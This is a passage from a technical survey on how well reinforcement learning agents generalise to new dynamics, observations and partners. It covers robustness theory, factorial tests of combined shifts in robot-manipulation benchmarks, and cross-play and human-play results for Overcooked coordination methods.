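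The theorem requires robustness to interventions on all the environment's variables and does not cover changes of goal. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. Diagnosing a patient from a fixed set of symptoms fits this assumption, but cooking, walking and working with a partner who reacts do not. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to tasks where the agent's decisions do affect the environment.

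The theorem also does not provide a way to learn the causal model. Records in which blue and ice always occur together do not show whether painting a floor blue would make it slippery. The agent needs experiments or further assumptions to find out.

### Worst-case training helps against opponents and costs with partners

A robust MDP gives up average return to protect against the worst physics. Whether this is worthwhile with another player depends on what that player wants. In the passage game, suppose the agent steps left with probability $q$ and its partner steps left with probability $p$. They pass when they choose the same side, so the agent's guaranteed return is

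$$\min_p\left[qp + (1-q)(1-p)\right] = \min(q,\, 1-q).$$

The guarantee is highest at $q = 0.5$, so an agent trained for the worst case chooses at random and averages 0.5 with every partner. If nine in ten partners stepped left, always stepping left would earn 0.9 on average. The worst-case agent earns 0.4 less in exchange for protection against a partner who always steps the wrong way.

If the other player instead wants to block the passage, an agent that always steps left will earn 0 once the blocker learns its habit. A random choice secures 0.5, the most any policy can guarantee. The agent's payoffs are the same in both versions, but the best training objective is different. Ahmed and colleagues list as an open problem whether to maximise average return or avoid failure on every task.

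### Similar environments can still be hard to learn

No method can succeed on every possible test, so progress in generalisation depends on assumptions about how the test resembles training. Kirk and colleagues expect an analogue of Wolpert and Macready's (1997) "no free lunch" theorem to apply, so improving generalisation in some settings could harm it in others. They do not prove this, but the corridor is a simple example. An agent trained only with $b = +1$ does well to expect the same in a new corridor if most corridors work that way. If both values are equally likely, neither first press is better on average.

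A natural assumption is that the environments are similar. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, studied how much similarity is enough. In their setting, all environments have the same states and actions, an episode lasts $H$ steps, and its total reward is at most 1. For any state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the probability of any set of next states differs by at most $\xi_{tr}$. If $V_M(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, a classical result called the simulation lemma gives

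$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le H(\xi_r + \xi_{tr}).$$

With 100 steps and both differences at 0.0001, a policy's returns in two environments can differ by at most 0.02, so an agent can train in one and do almost as well in the other. If the rewards differ by 0.01 per step, the bound rises to 1, which is uninformative because returns already lie between 0 and 1.

Malik and colleagues then added the condition that one policy is nearly optimal from the starting state in every environment. They call the combination *Weak Proximity*. In its exact form, it includes a version of unchanged optimality. They proved that learning can still require exponentially many queries, even if all of the following hold:

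- The environments have identical, deterministic transitions, and their rewards differ only by an amount of order $1/H$ at each step.
- Each environment is easy to solve by itself.
- The learner can query any state directly without having to reach it.

With $|A|$ actions, $H$ steps and $d$ numbers describing each state and action, the learner may need on the order of $\min(|A|^H, 2^d)$ queries to get within 0.25 of the best average return of any linear policy. For two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 numbers, this is about $10^{15}$ queries. The same holds when the rewards are identical and the transitions differ slightly. The result also applies to learning a shared representation, if that representation would make the task easy.

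In a simplified example, an agent is placed in one of two kitchens and starts by entering room X or room Y. In room Y, the same action earns 1 point in both kitchens. In room X, left earns 1 point in the first kitchen and right earns 1 in the second, while the other choice earns 0. Solving each kitchen separately makes both rooms look worth 1 point. But a policy that must serve both kitchens without knowing which one it is in averages only 0.5 in room X. Comparing two rooms is easy, but the number of routes grows exponentially when every step adds another choice.

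*Strong Proximity* requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, which rules out room X. If it is exactly optimal, then for any state $s$

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[\max_\pi V_M^s(\pi)\right] = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_M\left[V_M^s(\pi)\right],$$

where $V_M^s(\pi)$ is the return from $s$ onwards. The average of the separate best returns is then something a single policy can achieve. The learner can build its route one step at a time by trying each action in a sample of environments, estimating the best return from the next state, and keeping the action with the highest average. The number of queries grows only polynomially.

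This guarantee requires deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment, so it excludes changes in friction, reversed controls and partners who behave differently. It also weakens if the shared policy is only nearly optimal. A shortfall of 0.001 at each state can increase the possible loss over 50 steps by as much as 0.15. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, and their negative result concerns the worst case, so neither result predicts how hard an ordinary benchmark will be. Together they show that even a policy that is optimal in every environment can be impractical to find.

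### Contexts the agent can influence

Biedenkapp proposes to classify contexts by whether the learner can influence them. *Allogenic* contexts are imposed by the environment whatever the learner does, such as gravity, a payload's weight or the layout of a building. *Autogenic* contexts come from the learner's behaviour or internal state, such as wear on its motors. Another agent is autogenic if it reacts to the learner, but allogenic if it follows a fixed plan regardless of what the learner does, in which case the learner can treat it as a stable physical constraint.

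This classification fits the corridor example better than the four kinds of shift do. Reversed controls, a mirrored camera and a driver who always inverts commands are all allogenic, and the same strategy works for each. The driver who corrects mistakes is autogenic and needs a different strategy. An agent can estimate an allogenic context that stays constant and then rely on the estimate, but when the context is autogenic, the agent must also predict how its next action will change the context.

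The classification does not resolve the other conflicts. Floor colour is allogenic whether it is decoration or a warning of ice, so the agent cannot use the label to decide whether to ignore it. Partners who always step left and partners who always step right are both allogenic, but the agent must respond to them in opposite ways. The labels also depend on the viewpoint, as Biedenkapp acknowledges. A context that is allogenic for one agent can be autogenic for a central system that evaluates the whole team.

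Biedenkapp also suggests that agents could learn about allogenic and autogenic contexts on different timescales, because allogenic contexts change rarely and abruptly while autogenic ones change gradually. But the driver in the corridor switches abruptly in response to a single move, and limb failure, one of his own examples of an autogenic context, can also be sudden.

The proposal includes no experiments and leaves open how an agent would learn which contexts it can influence. In the corridor, the agent could find out by pressing "right" twice. If the wiring is reversed, the distance grows both times, so the agent switches to "left" and arrives after nine steps instead of seven. If the driver is correcting mistakes, the distance grows once and then shrinks, so the agent keeps pressing "right" and arrives after seven.

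## Testing an agent against several changes at once

An agent's scores on each change alone do not determine how it will do when the changes occur together. In the corridor from the previous section, an agent trained with normal controls and a normal camera never reaches the goal if only the controls are reversed or only the camera is mirrored. With both changes, the errors cancel and it always reaches the goal.

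An agent can also cope with each change alone but fail when they combine, for example when it has two sources of the same information and each change removes one. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated robots that had one camera on the wrist and another outside. Three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks with the outside camera blacked out. When both cameras were blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

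An agent's success rates under separate changes do not determine its success rate under all of them at once, even if the changes do not interact. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, give the example of two changes that each leave a 75% success rate. With both changes applied, the agent would succeed in 75% of cases if each change makes it fail in the same quarter of cases, but in only 50% if the failures do not overlap.

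### A factorial test

A *factorial test* runs the agent in every combination of the changes, and each combination is a *cell*. Four kinds of change, each on or off, give $2^4 = 16$ cells. With three levels each, such as none, mild and severe, there are $3^4 = 81$.

If an agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of $n$ independent episodes, the standard error of that rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

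With 100 episodes per cell and a success rate near one half, the standard error of each cell's success rate is 0.05. Two cells must therefore differ by about 0.14 for chance to be an unlikely explanation. At this precision, the 16-cell test takes 1,600 episodes and the 81-cell test takes 8,100.

The average effect of one shift is easier to measure, because every episode contributes to it. In the 16-cell test, 800 episodes have new dynamics and 800 do not, so the difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.025. A smaller design can cross two shifts. For example, the test of Cross Environment Co-Play combines familiar or novel partners with familiar or novel environments.

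Robot benchmarks often have too many factors to test every combination. In *VLA-GAUGE*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) first vary one factor at a time to set the strength of each change, then test a few selected combinations. They acknowledge that strict screening can miss important dependencies. For example, a change that does no harm alone may look safe to leave out even if it does harm in combination with others.

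### What counts as compounding

These invented success rates show how to check whether two changes interact:

| | Familiar dynamics | New dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar observations** | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| **New observations** | 0.72 | 0.30 |

New observations leave the agent with 80% of its original success rate, and new dynamics leave it with 70%. If these proportional losses were independent, the agent would keep 80% of 70%:

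$$p_{\text{both}} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}}\; p_{\text{dyn}}}{p_{\text{none}}} = \frac{0.72 \times 0.63}{0.90} = 0.504.$$

The measured rate of 0.30 is far below the predicted 0.504, so the changes compound. The prediction is calculated from three measured rates and has its own standard error, about 0.05 with 100 episodes per cell. The gap of 0.204 is about three times the combined standard error of the prediction and the measurement. A measured rate of 0.42 would have been inconclusive.

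Whether the changes compound also depends on the rule for combining their losses. Subtracting both losses from 0.90 predicts 0.45, while counting only the larger loss predicts 0.63. A measured 0.48 would count as compounding under the proportional rule but not under the subtractive one.

### Do changes compound for robots?

Much of the evidence on combined changes comes from tests with robot arms that pick up, move and open things. Most of the policies in these tests learned by imitation, meaning they were fitted to recorded demonstrations instead of learning from reward. Two of the studies appear to disagree.

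In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) concluded that the effects of most pairs of changes do not compound. They varied seven factors, including lighting, textures, camera position and distracting objects, and tested all 21 pairs in simulation and two on a real robot. For 16 of the simulated pairs, the success rate was within 6% of the rate for the harder change alone.

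Fei and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They used simulated tasks to test OpenVLA-OFT, a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It succeeded in 97.1% of the original tasks. They then ran 2,000 trials for each of six changes and each of the 15 possible pairs. The table shows some results from both studies, with predictions calculated from the single-change rates.

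| Study | Changes | Harder change alone | Proportional prediction | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, real robot | Table texture, background | 52.8% | 51.2% | 55.6% |
| Xie and colleagues, real robot | Table texture, distracting objects | 52.8% | 46.4% | 50.0% |
| Fei and colleagues | Background, lighting | 82.1% | 72.5% | 67.1% |
| Fei and colleagues | Background, camera | 57.3% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
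| Fei and colleagues | Camera, robot's starting pose | 39.1% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

All 15 pairs that Fei and colleagues tested fell below the proportional prediction, by 3 to 13 percentage points. The interaction was significant in 12 of them by the researchers' own statistical test.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of rule. Xie and colleagues compared each pair with the harder change alone. If the milder change lowers performance by only 5%, the proportional rule also predicts a result within 6% of the harder change, so their test cannot distinguish the two rules. The real-robot rates match 18 to 20 successes in 36 trials, and 36 trials are too few to distinguish them either. But by Xie and colleagues' measure, Fei and colleagues' pairs were 18% to 51% worse than the harder change, so the choice of rule does not explain all of the disagreement.

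The two studies also differed in their training and in the size of the changes. Xie and colleagues trained their simulated policies in environments that varied in every factor, and the two pairs they tested on a real robot used the factors with the most variety in the training data. Their widest setting moved the camera by at most 7.5 centimetres along each axis. OpenVLA-OFT had trained on the standard scenes, and Fei and colleagues moved its camera by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene. Changes may therefore compound less when training has covered similar variation, but neither study isolates this cause.

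*THE COLOSSEUM* (Pumacay, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tested many more changes together. Its benchmark has 20 tasks and 14 factors that can be changed, including colours, object sizes, camera position, friction and mass. Single changes reduced success by 30% to 50%, and all of them together reduced it by at least 75%. The success rate of PerAct, a policy that works from a three-dimensional map of the scene, fell from 34.5% to 6.4%.

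This large drop is not by itself evidence that the changes compound. If all 14 factors applied to a task and each independently reduced PerAct's remaining success by 11%, the total drop would be the same. Some factors do not apply to every task, and each test set had only 25 episodes. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan et al., 2026) keeps a condition with every change at once and extends the list of factors to 19.

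Newer models handle single changes better, but combinations remain much harder. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a model called ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of the 10,030 single-change variants in the LIBERO-Plus benchmark, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT. Xiao and colleagues found that the average robustness score across 12 models fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the combinations they selected went from one category of change to three. Fine-tuning one model on a chosen combination raised its score on that combination in new scenarios by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for fine-tuning on single changes. Some advantage was to be expected, because the test used the same combination.

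These results may not carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning, which encounter the consequences of their own mistakes during training. RIPT-VLA, one of the models in LIBERO-Plus, adds a stage of reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT. It averaged 68.4% on single changes, slightly below OpenVLA-OFT, but Fei and colleagues did not test it on pairs. DALI's results in the ball-and-cup task hint that combined changes can hurt reinforcement learning agents more than the proportional rule predicts. DALI scored 0.37 with both physical parameters outside the training ranges, compared with the roughly 0.49 that the rule predicts from its scores with one parameter outside. However, both changes were to the dynamics, and none of the robot benchmarks includes an unfamiliar partner.

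### Following the same case through each change

An average can also hide interactions between changes, because opposite effects can cancel out. Sawada and Kasahara compared outcomes case by case. They fixed 400 cases, each with a task, a starting position and a set of changes, and ran each case with each of six changes separately and then with all six together, at three levels of severity. The changes affected the camera, lighting, image quality, starting pose, execution of movements and wording of the instruction, so the test combined state, observation and dynamics shifts.

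An *emergent failure* is a case in which the robot succeeds under every separate change but fails under all six together. A *compensated success* is the reverse: the robot fails under at least one separate change but succeeds under the combination, like the agent in the corridor with reversed controls and a mirrored camera. If $S_{\text{each}}$ is the share of cases that survive every separate change and $S_{\text{all}}$ is the success rate under the combination, then

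$$S_{\text{all}} - S_{\text{each}} = R_{\text{compensated}} - R_{\text{emergent}},$$

where each $R$ is the share of cases of that type. The two types can cancel, as these results show:

| Model and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | +0.25 points |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | −4 points |
| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | −11 points |

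Combining the changes made no apparent difference to OpenVLA-OFT's average result, but it changed the outcome in more than a quarter of the cases. Emergent failures, in which an agent fails under combined changes after succeeding under each one separately, can also make up most of the failures. Under mild changes, VLA-JEPA failed in 13% of the combined runs, and three quarters of those failures were emergent.

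Some of these differences may be due to chance. VLA-JEPA chooses its movements partly at random, so it can succeed in one run and fail in an identical one. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for the models with random choices and found that the rates of both types stayed similar, but chance alone could also produce stable rates. The result for OpenVLA-OFT is stronger evidence because its choices are not random.

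### Why random seeds are not enough

A factorial test requires control over each factor. In a purely procedural benchmark such as Procgen, a new seed can change the layout, colours and objects together, so a low score does not show which change caused it.

Kirk and colleagues argue that benchmarks that generate environments from random seeds limit what researchers can learn, because the only meaningful choice is how many seeds to use for training. An experimenter cannot hold out one range of values, test one factor at a time or confirm that a test combination is new without first working through the generator's code. This makes progress on a specific weakness hard to measure.

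They would keep procedural generation, since it is often the only practical way to produce a large variety of layouts, but they prefer designs in which a generator fills in details while the experimenter controls the main factors. In *Obstacle Tower*, for example, a program generates the floor plans but the researcher can set the visual style. However, a controllable benchmark tests only the factors its designers thought to include.

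Of the 55 environments Kirk and colleagues surveyed, only *CausalWorld*, a set of simulated robot tasks, made it easy to vary states, observations, dynamics and rewards together. A benchmark for all the shifts this report covers would also need unfamiliar co-players.

### Holding out environments and partners

The experimenter must decide which values and combinations to keep out of training. Kirk and colleagues give an example in which training varies either friction or gravity from 0.5 to 1 while the other stays at 1. A test with both at 0.5 is a new combination of familiar values, while a test with friction at 0.2 is extrapolation beyond the training range. The two tests need separate scores. Both become easier if training sometimes varies friction and gravity together, because the agent can then learn how they interact.

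Held-out values may be very close to the training values. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a model on varied scenes, which raised its success rate with new camera positions from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training and test angles differed by only 5 degrees, so the result mainly shows that the model can handle views close to those it trained on. Xie and colleagues trained on 81 textures and tested on 81 others, and they also used separate distracting objects for training and testing.

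A partner trained by the same method from another seed is only a small change, like a nearby camera angle. As the *Hanabi* results showed, an agent can do well with such partners and much worse with people. A stronger test holds out entire training methods, conventions and levels of skill, and includes people where possible. To test new partners and new kitchens together, the experimenter should pair each held-out partner with each held-out kitchen. If the slow partners all appear in the large kitchens, the experimenter cannot separate the effect of partner speed from that of kitchen size.

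The uncertainty of a measured success rate depends on the number of different partners as well as the number of episodes. Suppose an agent always succeeds with partners who share its convention and always fails with the others. If half of all partners share it, 100 episodes with five partners provide only five independent results. The standard error is then about 0.22, rather than the 0.05 that 100 independent episodes would give. Sawada and Kasahara deal with a similar problem by resampling whole tasks, with all their cases, when they calculate uncertainty.

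Researchers also need a third set of environments and partners, separate from those used for training and testing, to choose among algorithms and saved versions of an agent. Zhao and colleagues found that choosing algorithms by training return led to the wrong choice when the goal was generalisation. Choosing by test score would make the final result look too good, because the winner may have been lucky on that test.

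### Putting unequal tasks on one scale

Raw returns from different tasks cannot simply be averaged. If one kitchen awards up to 200 points and another up to 60, the first will dominate. A common solution is to measure how far the agent gets from random play to a strong reference agent:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\text{agent}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{random}}}{\mathcal{R}_{\text{reference}} - \mathcal{R}_{\text{random}}}.$$

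Suppose random play earns 0 points in the first kitchen and 20 in the second, and the reference agent earns 200 and 60. An agent that earns 120 and 50 has normalised scores of 0.60 and 0.75, so it does relatively better in the second kitchen despite earning fewer points there. If the reference agent barely beats random play, the denominator is close to zero and small differences in points produce huge normalised scores. Such a task should be left out or reported separately.

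An agent's score under a combination of changes should be compared with the score of an agent trained under the same combination, because changes can make a task harder even for an agent that has practised it. Pumacay and colleagues found that the original version of PerAct scored 34.5% in unchanged scenes and 6.4% with all the changes present. A version trained with all the changes still reached just 27.5%, so part of the original version's drop may reflect harder tasks. When the change is an unfamiliar partner, the best comparison is with an agent trained for that partner, since no agent can earn a full score in a kitchen that needs two cooks if the other one does nothing.

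*THE COLOSSEUM* ranks policies by the percentage change in their success rate relative to unchanged scenes. This measure is undefined for a policy that never succeeds in unchanged scenes and, like the generalisation gap, it can favour weak policies. For example, a policy whose success rate falls from 10% to 9% ranks above one whose rate falls from 90% to 72%. Reports should therefore give the success rates in both unchanged and changed scenes alongside the percentage change.

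### Averages and worst cells

An average over cells depends on how many cells of each type the benchmark contains. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) groups changes by where they enter the robot's control loop, and has ten types of visual change, three that affect the execution of actions and two that affect the environment. An unweighted average over these types gives visual changes five times the weight of environmental ones. If designers know how often each combination will occur in use, they can weight the cells accordingly. Otherwise, they can give each group equal weight and publish the separate scores.

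Even a well-weighted average can hide a serious failure. Suppose one agent succeeds 70% of the time in each of the 16 cells of a factorial test. Another succeeds 80% of the time in 12 cells but only 40% of the time in the four that combine new dynamics with a new partner. Both average 70%, but only the second has a weakness that could rule it out for some uses. In Fei and colleagues' tests, the average over the 15 pairs of changes was 40.4%, but the result for the worst pair, a new camera position with a new starting pose, was 19.1%.

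The worst measured cell tends to look worse than it is. If all 16 cells had a true success rate of 0.50 and each had 100 episodes, the lowest measured rate would average about 0.41 by chance. Re-estimating the worst cell's success rate from new episodes alone removes this bias. Another option is to report a low percentile across many tasks, as in the XLand evaluation, since this depends less on a single unlucky result.

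## Whether training for one kind of change helps with another

An agent that has practised in many kitchens might also work better with unfamiliar partners, even if it has never met one. To measure such a benefit, let $\pi_0$ be an agent trained without variation and $\pi_A$ an agent trained for the same number of steps with change $A$. If $J_B$ is the average return in a test that contains only change $B$, the benefit is

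$$\Delta_{A \to B} = J_B(\pi_A) - J_B(\pi_0).$$

Four kinds of change make 12 such pairs, and most of the evidence concerns just one of them, from varied layouts to new partners.

### Ordinary and specialised algorithms in 2018

Early researchers each tested their generalisation methods in their own environments. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) compared several methods on the same six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They varied two or three physical parameters in each task, such as force, mass, length or friction. Every task had a fixed version with default physics, a random version that drew each parameter from a range around its default, and an extreme version with values outside that range.

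They compared two ordinary algorithms, PPO and A2C (another method that trains a policy alongside a value function), with two specialised schemes built on them. EPOpt trains mainly on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns, a milder form of training for the worst case. RL² gives the agent a memory that lasts two episodes under the same physics, so that it can work out the physics. The table shows average success rates. The versions without RL² had no memory.

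| Method | Trained and tested on fixed physics | Trained and tested on random physics | Tested outside the training physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78% | 77% | 64% |
| PPO | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| EPOpt with A2C | 2% | 8% | 2% |
| EPOpt with PPO | 85% | 85% | 59% |
| RL² with A2C | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| RL² with PPO | 22% | 30% | 21% |

Packer and colleagues concluded that ordinary algorithms generalised better than the specialised ones, and that simply training on varied physics was often enough to generalise to similar physics. The exception was EPOpt with PPO, which did better than plain PPO in the three tasks with continuous actions but worse in the other three.

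The low scores for RL² are weak evidence against having agents infer the physics. Recurrent PPO without RL² succeeded only 27% of the time under fixed physics, so the recurrent networks were hard to train even when there was nothing to infer. Rapid Motor Adaptation later inferred the physics successfully by training a separate estimator. The last column also mixes different tests, since it is the geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from agents trained only on fixed physics.

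All of these changes were to the dynamics, so the experiment could not show whether practice with varied physics helps with anything else.

### Between appearance and physics

Few studies train an agent against visual changes and then test it on physical ones, or the reverse. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2019 that the other recent studies of generalisation in continuous control had each covered only some of the relevant changes. In 2026, Wibowo and colleagues found that each of the studies they selected tested only some parts of the interaction between agent and environment, and that none tested a change in how the agent observes its state. They also found that the ranking of methods depended on which part changed, both in published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments. A method's success against one change is therefore poor evidence of its success against another, but these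 rankings do not measure $\Delta_{A \to B}$.

There is good reason to expect that training on changes in appearance will help little with changes in physics, and vice versa. *Robust Visual Domain Randomization for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that random visuals should leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, while random dynamics should teach it to adapt. If a cook has trained on floors of a thousand colours, it has learned to walk the same way on all of them, which does not prepare it for an icy one. Training on ice may have taught it to shorten its steps after a slide, but it may still fail to find the pot when someone repaints the kitchen.

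The corridor with the hidden bit is an exception. Reversed controls and a mirrored camera require the same response there, so practice with one carries over to the other.

*Dynamic Noises of Multi-Agent Environments Can Improve Generalization* (Akrout, Feriani and McLeod, 2022) also gives limited evidence on whether randomness in other agents' behaviour helps with new dynamics. Its policies chose lockdowns and other measures in a simulated epidemic. At new infection rates, reward fell by about 2.3% in a simulator made of many individuals who infected one another at random, and by about 8% in one based on smooth equations. However, each policy was evaluated in the type of simulator it had trained in, and the individuals had no strategies of their own.

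### When a partner problem is really a state problem

An agent can fail with a new partner because the two follow incompatible conventions, or because the partner leads it into a state it never encountered in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes, starting with a guessing game.

Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of $N$ buttons. If she presses button $a$, bulb $2a + p$ lights up, where $p$ is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. For example, button 3 lights bulb 6 for a cat and bulb 7 for a dog. Bob sees only the bulb and must name the animal. He can always answer correctly by checking whether the bulb's number is even or odd, so the players do not need to agree on a button.

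Ten pairs of agents, each with an Alice and a Bob, trained by self-play but failed when they swapped partners. Each Bob had learned the meaning of only the bulbs its own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

Gessler and colleagues then applied the idea to the five standard *Overcooked* kitchens, with a method they call state augmentation:

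1. Pair each of ten agents with every other and let them play.
2. Save every tenth state from these games in a shared buffer.
3. Train each agent with copies of itself, starting each episode from a random state in the buffer.
4. Repeat for ten rounds, keeping the total number of training steps the same as in ordinary self-play.

Like Explore-Go, this method gives the agent practice from unusual starting points, but it takes them from other agents' games. The agents never train together, so they cannot agree on conventions directly. The table compares average scores in self-play and cross-play.

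| Kitchen | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | State augmentation: self-play | State augmentation: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens already had almost no gap between self-play and cross-play scores. In the other three, cross-play scores rose by 55 to 102 points, even though each agent still trained only with itself. A gap of 71 points remained in Coordination Ring, partly because self-play scores had also risen. Much of the apparent failure to coordinate was therefore due to poor coverage of states, and Gessler and colleagues conclude that *Overcooked* is not a suitable test of zero-shot coordination.

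The result is limited because the ten agents that filled the buffer were also the test partners. A person, or an agent trained by another method, could create states that the buffer lacks. Starting from the same states might also have nudged the agents towards similar strategies, even without joint training.

The finding suggests another reason why methods such as Fictitious Co-Play work. Training with varied partners also takes the agent into more states, which may account for much of the benefit in these kitchens.

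### Tasks where wider coverage is not enough

More practice in a state helps only if the agent can tell from that state what to do. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which the agent often cannot. Each cook sees only a limited area, there are several recipes, and only one cook can see which recipe to prepare. Delivering the wrong soup can lose 20 points.

The new kitchens come in three types. In the first, the informed cook can press a button that shows the recipe to its partner, for a small penalty. The second has no button, but both cooks learn after each delivery whether the soup was right, so they could work out signals as they play. The third has neither a button nor feedback, and the uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from the ingredients its partner puts in the pot.

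The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores in the simpler kitchen of each type.

| Method | Recipe button | Feedback after delivery | Demonstration only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| State augmentation | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

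Agents trained by self-play avoided the penalty for pressing the button by developing private codes, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. With a new partner, they often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup. State augmentation helped little in the first two kitchens. An onion on the counter may mean "cook onions" to one agent and "cook broccoli" to another, and starting many episodes with an onion there does not teach an agent which meaning a new partner uses.

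State augmentation helped much more in the demonstration kitchen, probably because an ingredient in the pot is direct evidence of the recipe and does not depend on a code. But in the larger version of that kitchen, it raised the cross-play score only from 40 to 60. Other-Play, which shuffled the ingredients in the recipes during training, mostly raised negative scores to around zero. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play scores in the first two kitchens but was weak even in self-play, possibly because its partner pool was small.

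### Varied layouts and new partners

State augmentation takes unusual states from other agents' games, but a level generator can supply them without any other agents. In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021) trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 generated levels of four games, including *Overcooked*, then had agents from different training runs play together. On unfamiliar *Overcooked* levels, an agent's score rose with the number of levels it had trained on and with the number its partner had trained on. On familiar levels, the highest *Overcooked* scores came from agents trained on 100 or 1,000 levels rather than 10,000.

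Jha and colleagues compared varied layouts with varied partners directly. Their method, Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), trains a single policy $\pi$ by self-play and draws a new layout $m$ for each episode:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{m}\left[\mathcal{R}(\pi, \pi; m)\right].$$

It has no population of partners and no extra reward for diversity, so any improvement with strangers has to come from the layouts.

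They first tested CEC in the Dual Destination game. Two players start on opposite sides of a small open grid with two goal squares. A player loses 1 point per step, and both players earn 3 points for every step they spend on different goals. In the fixed layout, both goals are equally far from both players, so the players must somehow avoid choosing the same one.

CEC scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on a layout it had never trained on, where a score of 1 is the 200 points that 100 steps on the goals would earn. An oracle that responds perfectly to its partner scores 0.955, because it loses a point on each of the three steps it takes to reach a goal and then earns 2 points a step for the remaining 97 ($-3 + 97 \times 2 = 191$). Ordinary self-play and Fictitious Co-Play both trained on the layout but scored significantly lower than CEC. On 100 new layouts, CEC scored 0.966, while Fictitious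 Co-Play failed once the goals and players had moved.

Training on varied layouts clearly helped with new partners. CEC did better than ordinary self-play even though it faced both a new layout and a new partner, while self-play faced only a new partner. CEC kept its advantage when each player could see only the squares around it, scoring 0.74 against 0.61 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.03 for self-play. However, CEC depended on memory, and a version without it never reached a positive reward in the original game.

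For *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ solvable kitchens. It takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places the pots, ingredients, plates and serving areas at random, and sometimes rotates the result by 90 degrees. They kept the original five kitchens out of CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion steps.

In the original kitchens, CEC had higher average cross-play scores than self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T, which had all trained in those kitchens. In 100 newly generated kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero. Training with varied or partly random partners had not prepared them even for moved pots and counters. CEC still delivered soup, but the new kitchens used the same five sets of walls as its training kitchens, so they were less unfamiliar than the number of possible kitchens suggests.

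Agents trained by the same method may score well together only because they all circle the kitchen in the same direction. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained by different methods. CEC agents worked with the others about as well as agents trained with a population of partners did.

### Results with people

Eighty people played with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. CEC scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T. Unlike CEC, both of those methods had trained in the test kitchen. Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents that had trained in a different kitchen could not cooperate with people at all, and participants found them the most frustrating partners.

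The agents ranked differently in participants' ratings than in the scores. Participants rated CEC as the most adaptable and most enjoyable partner, and it collided with them less often than the other agents did. Jha and colleagues suggest that adapting to a person with a poor strategy may lower CEC's score. An agent that gets out of the way is pleasant to work with, but it may deliver fewer soups than one that sticks to an efficient routine.

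### Fine-tuning gives up generality

Further training in a particular kitchen can reduce CEC's disadvantage there. Jha and colleagues made five copies of a trained CEC agent and gave each copy another 100 million steps of self-play in one of the original kitchens. This was about 3% of the original training, but it substantially raised cross-play scores in those kitchens. People also rated the fine-tuned agents significantly higher than E3T.

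The fine-tuned agents then averaged about 42 points in the 100 generated kitchens, significantly less than the original CEC agent. They still did better there than the agents trained in a single kitchen from the start, so they kept some of their general skill.

McKee and colleagues found the same trade-off from the other direction. They rated teams in Capture the Flag with the Elo system, in which a higher number means a stronger player:

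| Training levels | Rating on a familiar level | Rating on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 604 | 258 |
| 10 | 882 | 773 |
| 100 | 1,245 | 1,248 |
| 1,000 | 1,142 | 1,349 |
| 10,000 | 1,124 | 1,369 |

Training on more levels, up to 100, improved the agent's ratings on both the familiar level and new ones. Beyond 100, its ratings on new levels still rose slightly, but its rating on the familiar level fell. A designer who knows the one kitchen an agent will work in should therefore fine-tune it there, and keep the original network if the agent may later have to work in a different kitchen.

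### Why varied layouts discourage some conventions

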